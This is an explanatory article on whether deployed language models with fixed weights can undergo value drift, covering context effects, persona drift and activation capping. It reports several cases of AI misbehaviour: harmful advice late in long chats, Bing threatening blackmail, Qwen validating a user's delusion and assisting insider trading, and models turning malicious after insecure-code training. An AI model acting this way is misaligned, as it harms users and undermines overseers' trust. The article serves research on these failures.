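# Value drift in AI models whose weights stay fixed during deployment

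## What stays fixed and what can change in a deployed model

Value drift is an unintended change over time in what a system treats as good or worth doing. Writers on artificial intelligence were using the term by 2008 to describe machines that learn as they operate or rewrite their own code. Companies train the language models behind today's chatbots on very large amounts of text, then deploy them with fixed weights (the models' internal numbers). Conversations don't alter these weights, but a model's behaviour can still change within one long chat or from one month to the next. Researchers disagree about which of those changes, if any, are changes in values.

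OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT may correctly point someone in distress to a hotline when they first mention suicide, but many messages later may give an answer that violates the company's safeguards. OpenAI attributed this to the possibility that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation grows. That can't be literally true if the same model gives both answers, because the weights that safety training produced are identical at turn 1 and turn 100. A second person who opened a new chat during turn 100 would get the model exactly as it was at turn 1. The cause must therefore be something other than a change in the weights.

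### What goes into an answer

A model's weights stay fixed during deployment. These are numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that are set in training and determine how the model turns input into output. The input, called the context, is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider or an app developer and which users usually don't see. The earlier turns of the conversation and the latest message follow. The model carries nothing over from one answer to the next, so the chat software supplies the conversation again each time. By turn 100, the context has gained 99 exchanges, and the model wrote half of the messages in them.

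Contexts can get very long. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to developers in April 2026, takes in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. When a conversation nears the limit, the software can replace the long context with a summary so that work can continue, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, that instruction no longer reaches the model.

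Memory and retrieval add material from outside the conversation to the model's context without changing its weights. Memory is text or data that the software saves from one session and supplies to later ones, such as a note that the user is a nurse. Retrieval means fetching outside text, such as a web page or a company handbook, and placing it in the context before the model answers.

Chance also affects a model's answers. In a given context, the weights determine a probability for every possible next token. In a process called sampling, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently, and as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, two test runs of an unchanged model may not give the same result. In the case of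 turn 100, suppose every turn has a 1% chance of a bad answer, independent of earlier turns. The chance of at least one bad answer over 100 turns is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single failure late in a conversation is therefore weak evidence that anything changed; one has to show that the probability of a bad answer changed.

Over months, the same model name can come to refer to different weights. A snapshot is one dated version of a model with one set of weights. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new snapshot. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic's page for developers who use its Claude models, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to a single snapshot that Anthropic does not update. The software around a snapshot can still change. Anthropic warns that updates to the router that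 directs requests, the safety classifiers (programs that screen text for harmful content) and the sampling logic occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour while the weights stay the same. Operators can also change a model's settings. For example, many models can write out reasoning before they answer, and Kaplan notes that operators shorten or disable this step to save time and money.

### What value drift first meant

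People began using the term without any of this machinery in mind. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel (2008) used "goal drift" to describe a system that starts with one top-level goal, revises its own code, and ends up with different goals as an unplanned consequence. He offered some mathematical tools for thinking about the problem but left open how severe it would be in practice.

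Later that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "value drift" for much the same danger in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). The post was part of his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might improve itself, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In Yudkowsky's default scenario, an AI first improves itself haphazardly, with changes that help overall but may shift its values. Once it is capable enough to improve itself with guarantees, its values "freeze (forever)" in whatever state they have reached.

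Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, gave the standard argument for why an agent would keep its goals fixed. An agent picks the actions that best serve the goals it has now. Rewriting its own goals is one possible action, and it affects everything the agent does afterwards, because an agent with new goals would work for those and perhaps against the old ones. In Omohundro's example, a malicious arsonist gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. By the agent's present standards such a change looks terrible, so it has reason to keep its goals clear and guard them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this goal-content integrity and restricted it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. A sensible agent revises its subgoals all the time as it learns. The same restriction applies to chatbots. A model that changes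 its advice because the user has mentioned an allergy has learned a fact, which should not be called drift.

Both men listed exceptions to the argument. An agent might adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and let others see this desire, because a credible threat deters attackers. It might delete a part of its goals that will almost never matter, to save storage. Bostrom also lists an agent that has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. The argument also assumes that the agent foresees what a change will do to it and judges the result by its current goals. Yudkowsky's haphazard self-improver lacks that foresight, so its values can change before they become fixed.

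In early accounts of value drift, a change in goals is a change in the agent's stored code, and each revision builds on the last. An ordinary deployed language model cannot write to its own weights, so each new chat starts from the same weights. If the model's values are stored there, fixed weights seem to rule out drift. However, researchers have proved, for a simplified model, that text in the context can affect the output just as a small change to the weights would.

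Use of the term "value drift" has moved away from self-modification. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Value Drift*, last updated in November 2024, applies the term to people as well as AI systems. For AI, it covers a system that "starts to interpret its goals differently" as it learns and interacts with the world. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time, where the agents are language models that carry out tasks on their own. The LessWrong discussion *Value drift threat models* goes further and argues that a rapid and permanent change of environment is enough to create the risk, because values then have to be extended to situations nobody had in mind when they formed.

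Memory also blurs the old line between a fixed model and one that modifies itself. *Agent Drift* (2026) treats drift as happening without weight updates, and describes the feedback through agents' shared memory as "implicit self-modification". Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal imagine an AI that needs long-term memory for months of research. Sometimes it thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. At other times it notices that its attitude to something like democracy has shifted, and cannot tell why. The three researchers doubt that their broader hypothesis, that repeated modification tends to make AI systems misaligned, holds for current language-model agents. Still, their scenario has the features of the 2008 stories, except that the AI adds to a file of notes instead of rewriting its code.

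Kaplan stays closer to the original sense. He defines a model's disposition as its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, and all the causes of drift he discusses alter the weights. A disposition is a tendency to do something in a certain kind of situation, which complicates the case of turn 100. A model that reliably behaves well in short chats and badly in very long ones may have had the same disposition all along, with a flaw that only long chats expose.

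### A notation and four routes of change

To distinguish these possibilities, we can write the model as a rule p(y | c, q), which gives the probability of answer y when the latest question is q and the rest of the context is c. The weights and the software around them together determine this rule. In the hotline case, the same worrying question might arrive at turn 1 with a short context c₁ and at turn 100 with a long context c₁₀₀. The probabilities p(y | c₁, q) and p(y | c₁₀₀, q) can differ greatly even though the rule p is the same.

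Now pick a behaviour to watch, such as giving harmful advice. Write x for a complete input, meaning a context together with a question, and b(x) for how often the model shows the behaviour on that input, which is the sum of p(y | c, q) over all the answers y that count as harmful advice. Let D_t(x) be the share of input x in everything people send the model at time t. These shares are the usage mix, and they add up to 1. The average behaviour at time t is then

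B(t) = Σₓ D_t(x) · b(x).

Providers' safety figures are often of this form. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to GPT-5 had cut by 65% the rate of answers that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations, going by recent traffic. A rate like that depends on how the model treats each input and also on which inputs people happened to send. If the provider changes the rule between time 1 and time 2, so that b becomes b′, the change in the average splits exactly into two parts:

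B(2) − B(1) = Σₓ D₂(x) · [b′(x) − b(x)] + Σₓ [D₂(x) − D₁(x)] · b(x).

The first sum is the effect of the new rule. It is zero as long as the weights and the surrounding software stay the same. The second sum is the effect of different inputs, and it can be large even when the model doesn't change.

Behaviour can change by four routes.

| Route | What changes | Example | Did the weights change? | Does a fresh session undo it? | Who could notice? |
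|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session growth | c gets longer during one session | A chatbot gives a hotline number at turn 1 and harmful advice at turn 100. | No | Yes | The user, or anyone who reads the whole conversation |
| Stored text | Memory or retrieval fills part of c | An assistant saves a note that its user hates being contradicted, and in later chats it stops correcting the user's mistakes. | No | No, if the software supplies the text again | The user, if the product shows the text; otherwise whoever runs the system |
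| Replacement | A new p under the old name | A provider points an alias at a new snapshot, and a question that got a frank answer last week now gets a refusal. | Yes with a new snapshot; no if only the software changed | No | The provider; customers only if they repeat old questions and compare |
| Usage shift | D_t | A coding assistant becomes popular for relationship advice, and flattery makes up a larger share of all its answers. | No | No | Whoever sees the traffic as a whole, usually the provider |

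Longer sessions and stored text also affect B(t), because D_t covers complete inputs, including their contexts. If everyone's chats got longer, the average would change even if the same people were asking about the same things. The formula alone cannot distinguish this from a change in who uses the model, so someone has to examine the new inputs.

A change in one session can also carry over to the next. A bad answer at turn 100 normally stops having an effect when the session ends, but if the software saves a summary of that session to memory, the summary can influence the next one. Stored text can also improve safety. OpenAI now gives ChatGPT short notes on safety-relevant context, called safety summaries, to help it recognise risks that only become clear over time.

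Providers routinely replace the model behind a name. OpenAI moved its developer alias chat-latest to a new snapshot on 28 May 2026, then again on 24 June and on 6 August. The May change also reached ordinary users, in an announced update to GPT-5.5 Instant that kept the model's name. OpenAI gave notice of these changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, points out that a business customer relies on a name, and the provider can change what the name stands for without asking. The study adds that an old audit result then no longer describes the model in use, and nothing in the result shows that it has expired. Asking the model whether it has changed does not help either because, as Kaplan observes, a model's description of itself comes from the same weights whose change is in question.

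### Where the values might be

Which of these routes can lead to value drift depends on where a model's values are. On one view, they are in the weights, so a model whose weights stay fixed cannot drift, even if it behaves badly late in a long conversation. On another, they belong to the persona, the character the model presents in a conversation, which can change while the weights do not. Some researchers consider the whole deployed system, with its memory, retrieval and software, and count a lasting change anywhere in it as drift. On a fourth view, values lie in the fit between a model and the people who use it, so new users with new purposes can cause drift even if the model would still answer every old question exactly as before.

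## The view that a model with fixed weights cannot drift

In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered that the model was a static file, that tens of thousands of servers ran identical copies of it, and that the company had not changed the temperature, the setting for how random its answers are. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his blog. By the same reasoning, if a model's values are in its weights and nobody changes the weights, the values can't change either.

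### The fixed-rule argument

The rule p(y | c, q) gives the probability of answer y to question q in context c. It has no term for the date or for anything the model did before, so the past can affect an answer only through the context. If someone saves the complete context from turn 100 of a conversation and submits it a year later to the same weights running under the same software, the answers will come from the same distribution, although individual answers may differ by chance.

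The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019) defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm may give a different output for the same input after it has learned from use. Chatbots don't quite fit the definition of "locked" because, as the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) points out, generative products can give variable outputs for the same input by design. But if "result" means a distribution of answers, a model with fixed weights and fixed software is locked. The FDA's glossary defines "data drift" as a change in the inputs that a deployed model receives. A locked model can perform worse because its patients have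 changed, but under this definition the drift is in the data.

A model's behavior depends on the software that runs it as well as on its weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model, which Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot, went from reasoning before 59% of its answers to reasoning before none, at the same requested low level of reasoning. A defender of the view can fairly reply that the software caused this change, but that means fixed weights alone don't guarantee the same distribution of answers next year.

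A fresh session also restores the starting behaviour, because it removes the accumulated context. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built on long coding sessions, found that compaction did not reliably undo persona drift, so a conversation that continues from a summary doesn't count as fresh.

On the fixed-rule view, the chatbot that gave a hotline number at turn 1 and harmful advice at turn 100 was already disposed on the day of its release to give that advice in that long context, but nobody had checked. Checking every context would have been impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ contexts of only a thousand tokens each. Tests of models' values have also covered a narrow range of situations. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) calls deployment context an "untested axis" because researchers who ask models to choose between pairs of outcomes have mostly varied incidental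 features of the prompt or put unrelated text in front of it, and have seldom changed the job the model was doing.

Kaplan found a harmful disposition that one kind of test missed. He trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, three quarters of them subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave harmful answers to 42%. A hospital that tested the model with reasoning on, and later switched reasoning off to save money, would have seen a sudden rise in harmful answers. But the disposition came from training, before the hospital used the model, and the new setting only exposed it.

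### Who holds the view

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the clearest statement of the practical case in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). It argues that when the weights are fixed, a government institute tests the same model that the developer releases, so the test result stays valid until the next update. The Initiative reserves the word "drift" for continual learning, in which a model updates its weights while it serves users. In its hypothetical example, users push back when a coding assistant called CodeBot refuses requests. Many of them turn out to have legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations CodeBot learns to refuse less. The Initiative does not count retrieval or memory as this kind of learning. Someone can delete a retrieved document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern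 from the weights. The Initiative acknowledges that providers disclose little about how often they update their models.

Other writers imply the view without arguing for it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post, describes continual learning as something that may allow a model's goals to change after deployment. It points out that, until recently, any conclusion a model reached by reflecting in a chat disappeared when the chat ended. In *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, Samuel Knoche compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, and observes that technical work on alignment assumes frozen weights.

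The hypothesis of Clymer and colleagues supports this view only in part. It counts changes to an AI system's long-term memory, as well as changes to its weights, among the "successive modifications" that lead to misalignment. They compare an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room, which loses its heat through the random motion of molecules. In a chatbot with fixed weights and no memory, nothing corresponds to that motion from one session to the next, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect lasting drift. It does give a reason to expect it in an assistant that keeps notes.

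Kaplan's position is also less strict than his list of causes suggests. He tested whether harmful examples in the prompt could cause drift without any training, and found no shift. If his definition of drift required new weights, he would not have needed an experiment.

Most of these authors were writing about quality or safety testing. Their argument extends to values only if we also assume that a model's values are part of its rule, and so cannot change while the rule stays the same.

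### Context as an implicit change of weights

The view depends on a clear distinction between giving a model new input and giving it new weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that new input can have exactly the same effect on a model's output as new weights.

A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, followed by a small network that processes the result. Take one block, and let x now stand for a single token and C for the context before it. Write A(x) for the list of numbers that the attention layer produces when x stands alone, and A(C, x) for the list it produces when x follows C. The small network multiplies this list by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed list of numbers b, and processes the sum further, which we can write as a function f. The block's output is then

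f(W·A(C, x) + b).

The context affects this output only through A(C, x). Let ΔA = A(C, x) − A(x) be the difference that the context makes. We want a matrix M that we can add to W so that the block gives the same output with no context at all. It is enough for the multiplication by the weight matrix to give the same result:

(W + M)·A(x) = W·A(C, x).

Since A(C, x) is A(x) + ΔA, the right-hand side equals W·A(x) + W·ΔA. Subtracting W·A(x) from both sides leaves

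M·A(x) = W·ΔA.

This matrix satisfies the equation:

M = (W·ΔA)·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Here A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying M by A(x) gives A(x)ᵀ·A(x) in the numerator, which equals the denominator, so the two cancel and leave W·ΔA. The rest of the block therefore receives the same numbers as it would with the context present. The formula works whenever A(x) is not zero.

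For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1).

- The context makes the difference ΔA = (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), and W·ΔA is also (0, 1).
- The sum of squares ‖A(x)‖² is 1² + 0² = 1.
- M is the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0), which gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0).
- W + M has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Without the context, the changed matrix turns (1, 0) into (1·1 + 0·0, 1·1 + 1·0) = (1, 1). This matches the result with the context, where the original matrix turns (1, 1) into (1, 1).

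Other matrices would also work. In the example, M could have any second column, because that column is multiplied by the zero in A(x). Dherin and colleagues proved that their formula gives the smallest possible change, measured by the sum of the squared entries.

The change is specific to the token. Suppose another token x′ has A(x′) = (0, 1) on its own and A(C, x′) = (1, 1) after the same context. The matrix that worked for x leaves (0, 1) unchanged, but the model with the context would get (1, 1), so x′ needs a different change. One matrix could serve both tokens, but a 2×2 matrix can generally match only two independent inputs, so a third token would usually need a different matrix. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed change probably cannot reproduce a context exactly. A fixed change can still approximate the context's effect. In a one-block model trained on linear regression,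 they fitted a fixed "thought patch" to as many as 100 tokens, and it also worked well on tokens not used in the fit.

Real models have many blocks, connections that carry a block's input around its layers, and steps that rescale the numbers. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extends the result to any token position, any block and designs with these features. Such blocks need a change to W and to a list of numbers that the small network adds in its last step, and each position still needs its own change. This result covers one step of generation, but an answer takes many. The revised paper by Dherin and colleagues also covers whole stacks of blocks. In a ten-layer model trained on linear regression, the outputs with the context matched those with changed weights to about a millionth.

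The theorem shows that, for each token, some change of weights would have had exactly the same effect as the context. This weakens one possible defence of the view, which is that context has only a superficial influence while training can change what a model is really like. In the regression experiments, the implied weight changes also closely resembled those from ordinary training on the same examples. The token-by-token changes can be written as steps of gradient descent, the usual method for training a model, but Dherin and colleagues caution against reading too much into this because any series of added changes fits that form.

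The theorem does not show that the model has become a different one. The computer never calculates M, and the stored weights remain W throughout. If the user deletes the context, the implied change disappears, and another user who opens a chat at the same moment starts with W. M depends only on the model's weights, C and x, so the original weights already determine how each context will affect the output. If a developer saved a thought patch into the model's file, the weights would change, and a defender of the view would agree that drift was possible.

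The result is also too general to show that a model's values have changed. It holds for any context and any weights, including the random weights a model has before training, so a weather report implies a change of weights just as 100 turns of flattery do. If an implied change of weights were enough for value drift, nearly every sentence a model reads would cause drift.

### Could any behaviour count as a change of values?

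Suppose a model with fixed weights is honest for fifty turns and then lies for fifty. A defender of this view can answer that the model was always disposed to lie in contexts like the later ones. If the model goes on to praise cruelty, the defender can give the same answer. No behaviour between weight updates could then show that the model's values had changed, so knowing that its values are stable would not help us predict its behaviour.

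The same argument applies to systems that everyone agrees can drift. CodeBot changes its weights as it talks to users, but its original weights and learning procedure together make up a fixed rule that maps its whole history to its next answer. A second copy with the same history would give answers from the same distribution. By this standard CodeBot never drifts, and neither does the self-improving AI in Yudkowsky's scenario. Following a fixed rule is therefore not enough to rule out drift, and a defender of the view has to explain why the rule in the weights is the one that matters.

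One explanation is that a user can remove the context and get the old behaviour back, but nobody can reliably remove six months of conversations from CodeBot's weights. This also makes part of the view testable. If someone resubmits a saved context or opens a fresh session, and the answers differ from the original ones by more than chance would explain, then the rule has changed and the defender was wrong about that model. The claim that values belong to the rule is a definition, so evidence can only show whether it is useful.

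Backups complicate this reply, because CodeBot's developer could also get the old behaviour back by restoring the launch weights. The defender can answer that CodeBot's change affected all its users until the developer intervened, while a change by turn 100 of one user's conversation doesn't affect anyone else's. These differences in reach and duration are a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but they don't settle whether something important changed within the one conversation.

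A comparison with people partly supports this view. A nurse may be gentle with patients and blunt with managers, and nobody thinks her values change as she walks from the ward to the office. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives a contrasting example of people who become less honest about how they spend their time because their employers reward billable hours. We might well say their values have changed, because the new habit lasts. A lawyer given the same timesheet as in her first week would now fill it in differently. A chatbot without memory would still treat a question from its first week as it did then, so in this respect it is like the nurse.

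However, people can act against their values. An honest man may lie after two nights without sleep and regret it the next day. We can say he acted against his values only because they are narrower than a complete list of what he would do in every situation. If a model's values were its entire rule, it could never act against them, and the harmful advice at turn 100 would express its values just as well as the hotline number at turn 1. A defender does better to identify values with a pattern in the rule, such as protecting people in distress, but such a pattern can hold in short conversations and fail in long ones.

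The defender would call that failure a flaw left over from training, and an opponent would call it drift, even if they agreed about every answer the model gives. A developer who sees a training flaw has reason to run longer test conversations before release, and one who sees drift has reason to monitor the model during use, though a developer could do both.

### Which variation was intended

"The same values responding to new input" is an informative description only if a defender specifies which differences in context should affect the model's behaviour. In the hotline case, the number should depend on the user's country, and the wording might depend on the user's age. Long conversations, flattery and repeated requests should not make harmful advice more likely. The defender therefore picks a behaviour, such as giving harmful advice, and a group of contexts that the model should treat alike,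 and claims that b(x), the rate of that behaviour, stays about the same across the group. A test can show that this claim is false even when the weights never change.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* notes that we expect a model's values to look different when someone tells it to play another character, and that we learn little from such shifts about what happens when only the setting changes. If a user instead spends fifty turns making a good case against the model's position on animal farming, it isn't obvious whether the model's answer should change. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) argues that one measurement can no longer establish how reliable a model is over long use, and that it is unclear which beliefs should change with experience and which should stay fixed. Defenders of the fixed-weights view need to decide whether each value they call stable should change with experience before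 they look at the transcripts, because afterwards they could count any change as intended.

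## The view that values belong to a character, and the character can drift

Some researchers think that a chatbot is always playing a character, even when nobody has asked it to, and that values such as honesty belong to the character. If so, those values can change during a conversation if the character changes, even though the weights stay the same.

The argument starts with pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Many different people speak in that text, and predicting what one of them will say next requires some representation of what that person believes and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after pre-training alone. The model received the start of a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her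 for a job that he is secretly pursuing himself. The model continued the story with David writing her a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only in light of what he wants.

In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforces answers that are helpful and honest. This makes the Assistant the default character, but the model can still produce others, depending on the context. In the hotline case, the chatbot may therefore have been playing a different character by turn 100, or a version of the Assistant with different traits.

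### From simulators to a selected persona

In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) compared a language model to the laws of physics. Students who pass an exam and students who fail it all obey those laws, but we attribute wrong answers to the student, not to physics. Knowledge and goals likewise belong to the characters in the text (the simulacra), janus argued, while the model (the simulator) is the unchanging law that produces them. A good predictor has to predict foolish and malicious characters as well as good ones, so skill at prediction does not commit a model to any particular goal.

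This account agrees with the fixed-weights view about the rule p(y | c, q), but holds that the values belong to a character. It also gives a reason to expect change, because the character that wrote the last sentence helps determine which character writes the next one. janus described a chain of agents in which each selects its successor.

janus was writing mostly about models that only predict text. After ChatGPT appeared, the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Janus' Simulators*, extended the idea to chatbots. On this account, punishing a model for simulating bad characters doesn't stop it from simulating. It starts to simulate a good character, the helpful Assistant.

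Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explained how a conversation can change the role a model plays. The system prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model plays that part, but the description is short and a long conversation can extend or overwrite it. The training text also supplies familiar plots, so a user who brings up a love triangle may get a reply in the character of the rejected lover found in many novels. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed love for one user and threatened others with blackmail. Shanahan and colleagues thought such episodes were best understood as role play.

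Shanahan and colleagues doubted that a model settles on one character at the start. Suppose a chatbot agrees to think of an object, and the user tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. Each answer had narrowed the range of possible objects without settling on one. Shanahan and colleagues think that a conversation narrows the range of possible characters in the same way.

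A value can drift only if the character already held it. Suppose a chatbot defends white lies at turn 80, when the subject first comes up. The conversation may have given the character a view on something it had no view about before. A tester could check by asking about white lies at turn 1 and regenerating the answer many times. If nearly all of those answers condemn white lies, the answer at turn 80 is a change, but if they are mixed, the character had no settled view at the start.

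The essay *the void* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, argues that developers gave the assistant character so few definite traits that models fill in the rest themselves, partly from what people write about chatbots. nostalgebraist concludes that developers are always writing a character, whether they mean to or not, and would do better to write a full one. A fully written character's refusals would follow from who it is, so users could predict them, whereas now refusals may depend on how the model interprets the character on a given run.

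Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, turned these ideas into a theory of training. In their theory, pre-training gives a model a range of characters with different probabilities, including many possible versions of the Assistant, some of them kind and others manipulative. Each example in post-training is evidence about which version is right. The theory explains why models trained to write insecure code that nobody had asked for also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious, so the training made malicious Assistants more probable. Nearly the same training did not have this effect when the user's message explicitly requested insecure code.

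Post-training narrows the range of characters without reducing it to one. Under the persona selection model, the context can therefore still change which Assistant a user meets, and Marks and colleagues use this to explain why many examples of bad behaviour in a prompt can override training. They also accept that a model can drop out of character altogether. A chatbot asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times may eventually produce text that resembles its training data, which a helpful person would not do.

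### Finding the Assistant inside a model

If characters are part of how a model works, researchers should be able to find traces of them in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text. At each layer, the activations for one token form a long list, or vector. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in three models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lindsey also worked on this study, which *The Persona Selection Model* cites as evidence.

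Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. To get each role's vector, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in the answers that played the role fully. They made separate vectors for partly played roles and dropped any vector based on fewer than ten answers, which left between 377 and 463 vectors per model. For the default Assistant, they used another 1,200 answers to the same questions, with a neutral system prompt or none.

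They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Ghosts and bards lay at one end of the main direction, and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant lay about 3% of the range from the consultants' end. It lay well inside the range along each of the next nine directions.

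Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role lined up with the main direction in each model, and the results were similar across all three, with a correlation above 0.92 for every pair. The next direction was also similar in Qwen and Llama, with a correlation of 0.89, but Gemma's matched theirs less well, at under 0.61. In ordinary chats, the persona directions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and most of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answer.

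The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simpler calculation. Let d be the vector for the default Assistant, and r₁, …, rₙ the vectors for the fully played roles. The axis is the difference between d and the average role:

v = d − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n.

If v is scaled to length 1, the position of an activation vector h along the axis is h · v, found by multiplying the matching entries of h and v and adding the results. A high number means the model's state resembles the default Assistant, and a low number means it resembles average role play.

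For example, let d = (4, 1) and let the two role vectors be (1, 2) and (1, 0). The average role is (1, 1). Subtracting it from d gives (3, 0), which scales to v = (1, 0). A state h = (2, 5) has position 2·1 + 5·0 = 2 along v, while the Assistant's position is 4.

At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the main direction from the component analysis was above 0.71 in all three models (1 would mean they point the same way). Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of averages for other models, because the main direction may not always separate the Assistant from the rest.

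To test whether the axis affects behaviour or only correlates with it, the researchers also pushed activations along it while a model was answering. When prompted to play an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When its activations were pushed away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. In models that had only been through pre-training, a push towards the Assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants and less likely to mention a religious purpose. The character view predicts something like this, since it holds that post-training selects a character from among those already present.

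### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether conversation alone can make a model's character drift, using other language models to play the user. They studied coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical talk about AI. For each type of conversation, they invented five users with 20 topics apiece, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran the experiment with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 as the user, and gave the tested model no system prompt.

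In coding and writing conversations, the models moved slightly and stayed within the Assistant's range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved far towards the role-play end. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. Lu and colleagues call it persona drift.

They also found that requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept a model near the Assistant end, while emotional confessions, requests for a particular literary voice and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away. In a statistical model, the user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but for only 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, and less on its previous position.

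That fits poorly with the word "drift", which suggests that small changes build up. A model that responds to the latest message is more like the nurse who is gentle on the ward and blunt in the office. One of the study's cases also suggests this. Qwen gave unethical advice for several turns after a prompt made it play an information broker who helped with insider trading. Then the user asked for harmless explanations, and Qwen's position returned to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs.

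However, the statistics do not rule out that drift builds up over a conversation. Someone who writes a distressed message at turn 12 has probably written others earlier, so the latest message also reflects the earlier conversation. A cleaner test would be to send the same message after several different conversation histories.

A change of character also has to be unintended to count as drift. Lu and colleagues studied some conversations that went wrong because the user set out to corrupt the model, and others that went wrong without anyone intending it. In one of the unintended cases, a simulated user came to believe that they were uncovering signs of consciousness in Qwen, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, which had hedged at first, replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real".

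### Harmful answers and activation capping

Lu and colleagues tested whether models behave worse when they leave the Assistant persona. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, then paired each opening with each of 440 harmful requests, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, for a total of 1.2 million conversations. The further the opening answer lay from the Assistant end, the more often the model went on to give harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

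Position accounts for between 15% and 27% of the variation in harm, based on the squares of those correlations. Much of the rest depends on which role the model is playing. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end. The researchers assigned the roles in this experiment, so it does not directly show that a model that drifts during a natural conversation becomes more harmful to the same degree.

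If a low position contributes to harm, then preventing low positions should reduce it. Activation capping does this while the model runs. The researchers choose a minimum position τ and replace each activation vector h with

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

When the position h · v is at or above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. When it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the position to τ. In the example above, with τ = 3, the state (2, 5) has position 2, so the minimum is 2 − 3 = −1 and the new state is (2, 5) + (1, 0) = (3, 5). The position rises to 3, while the second coordinate, which might represent the topic of the conversation, stays at 5.

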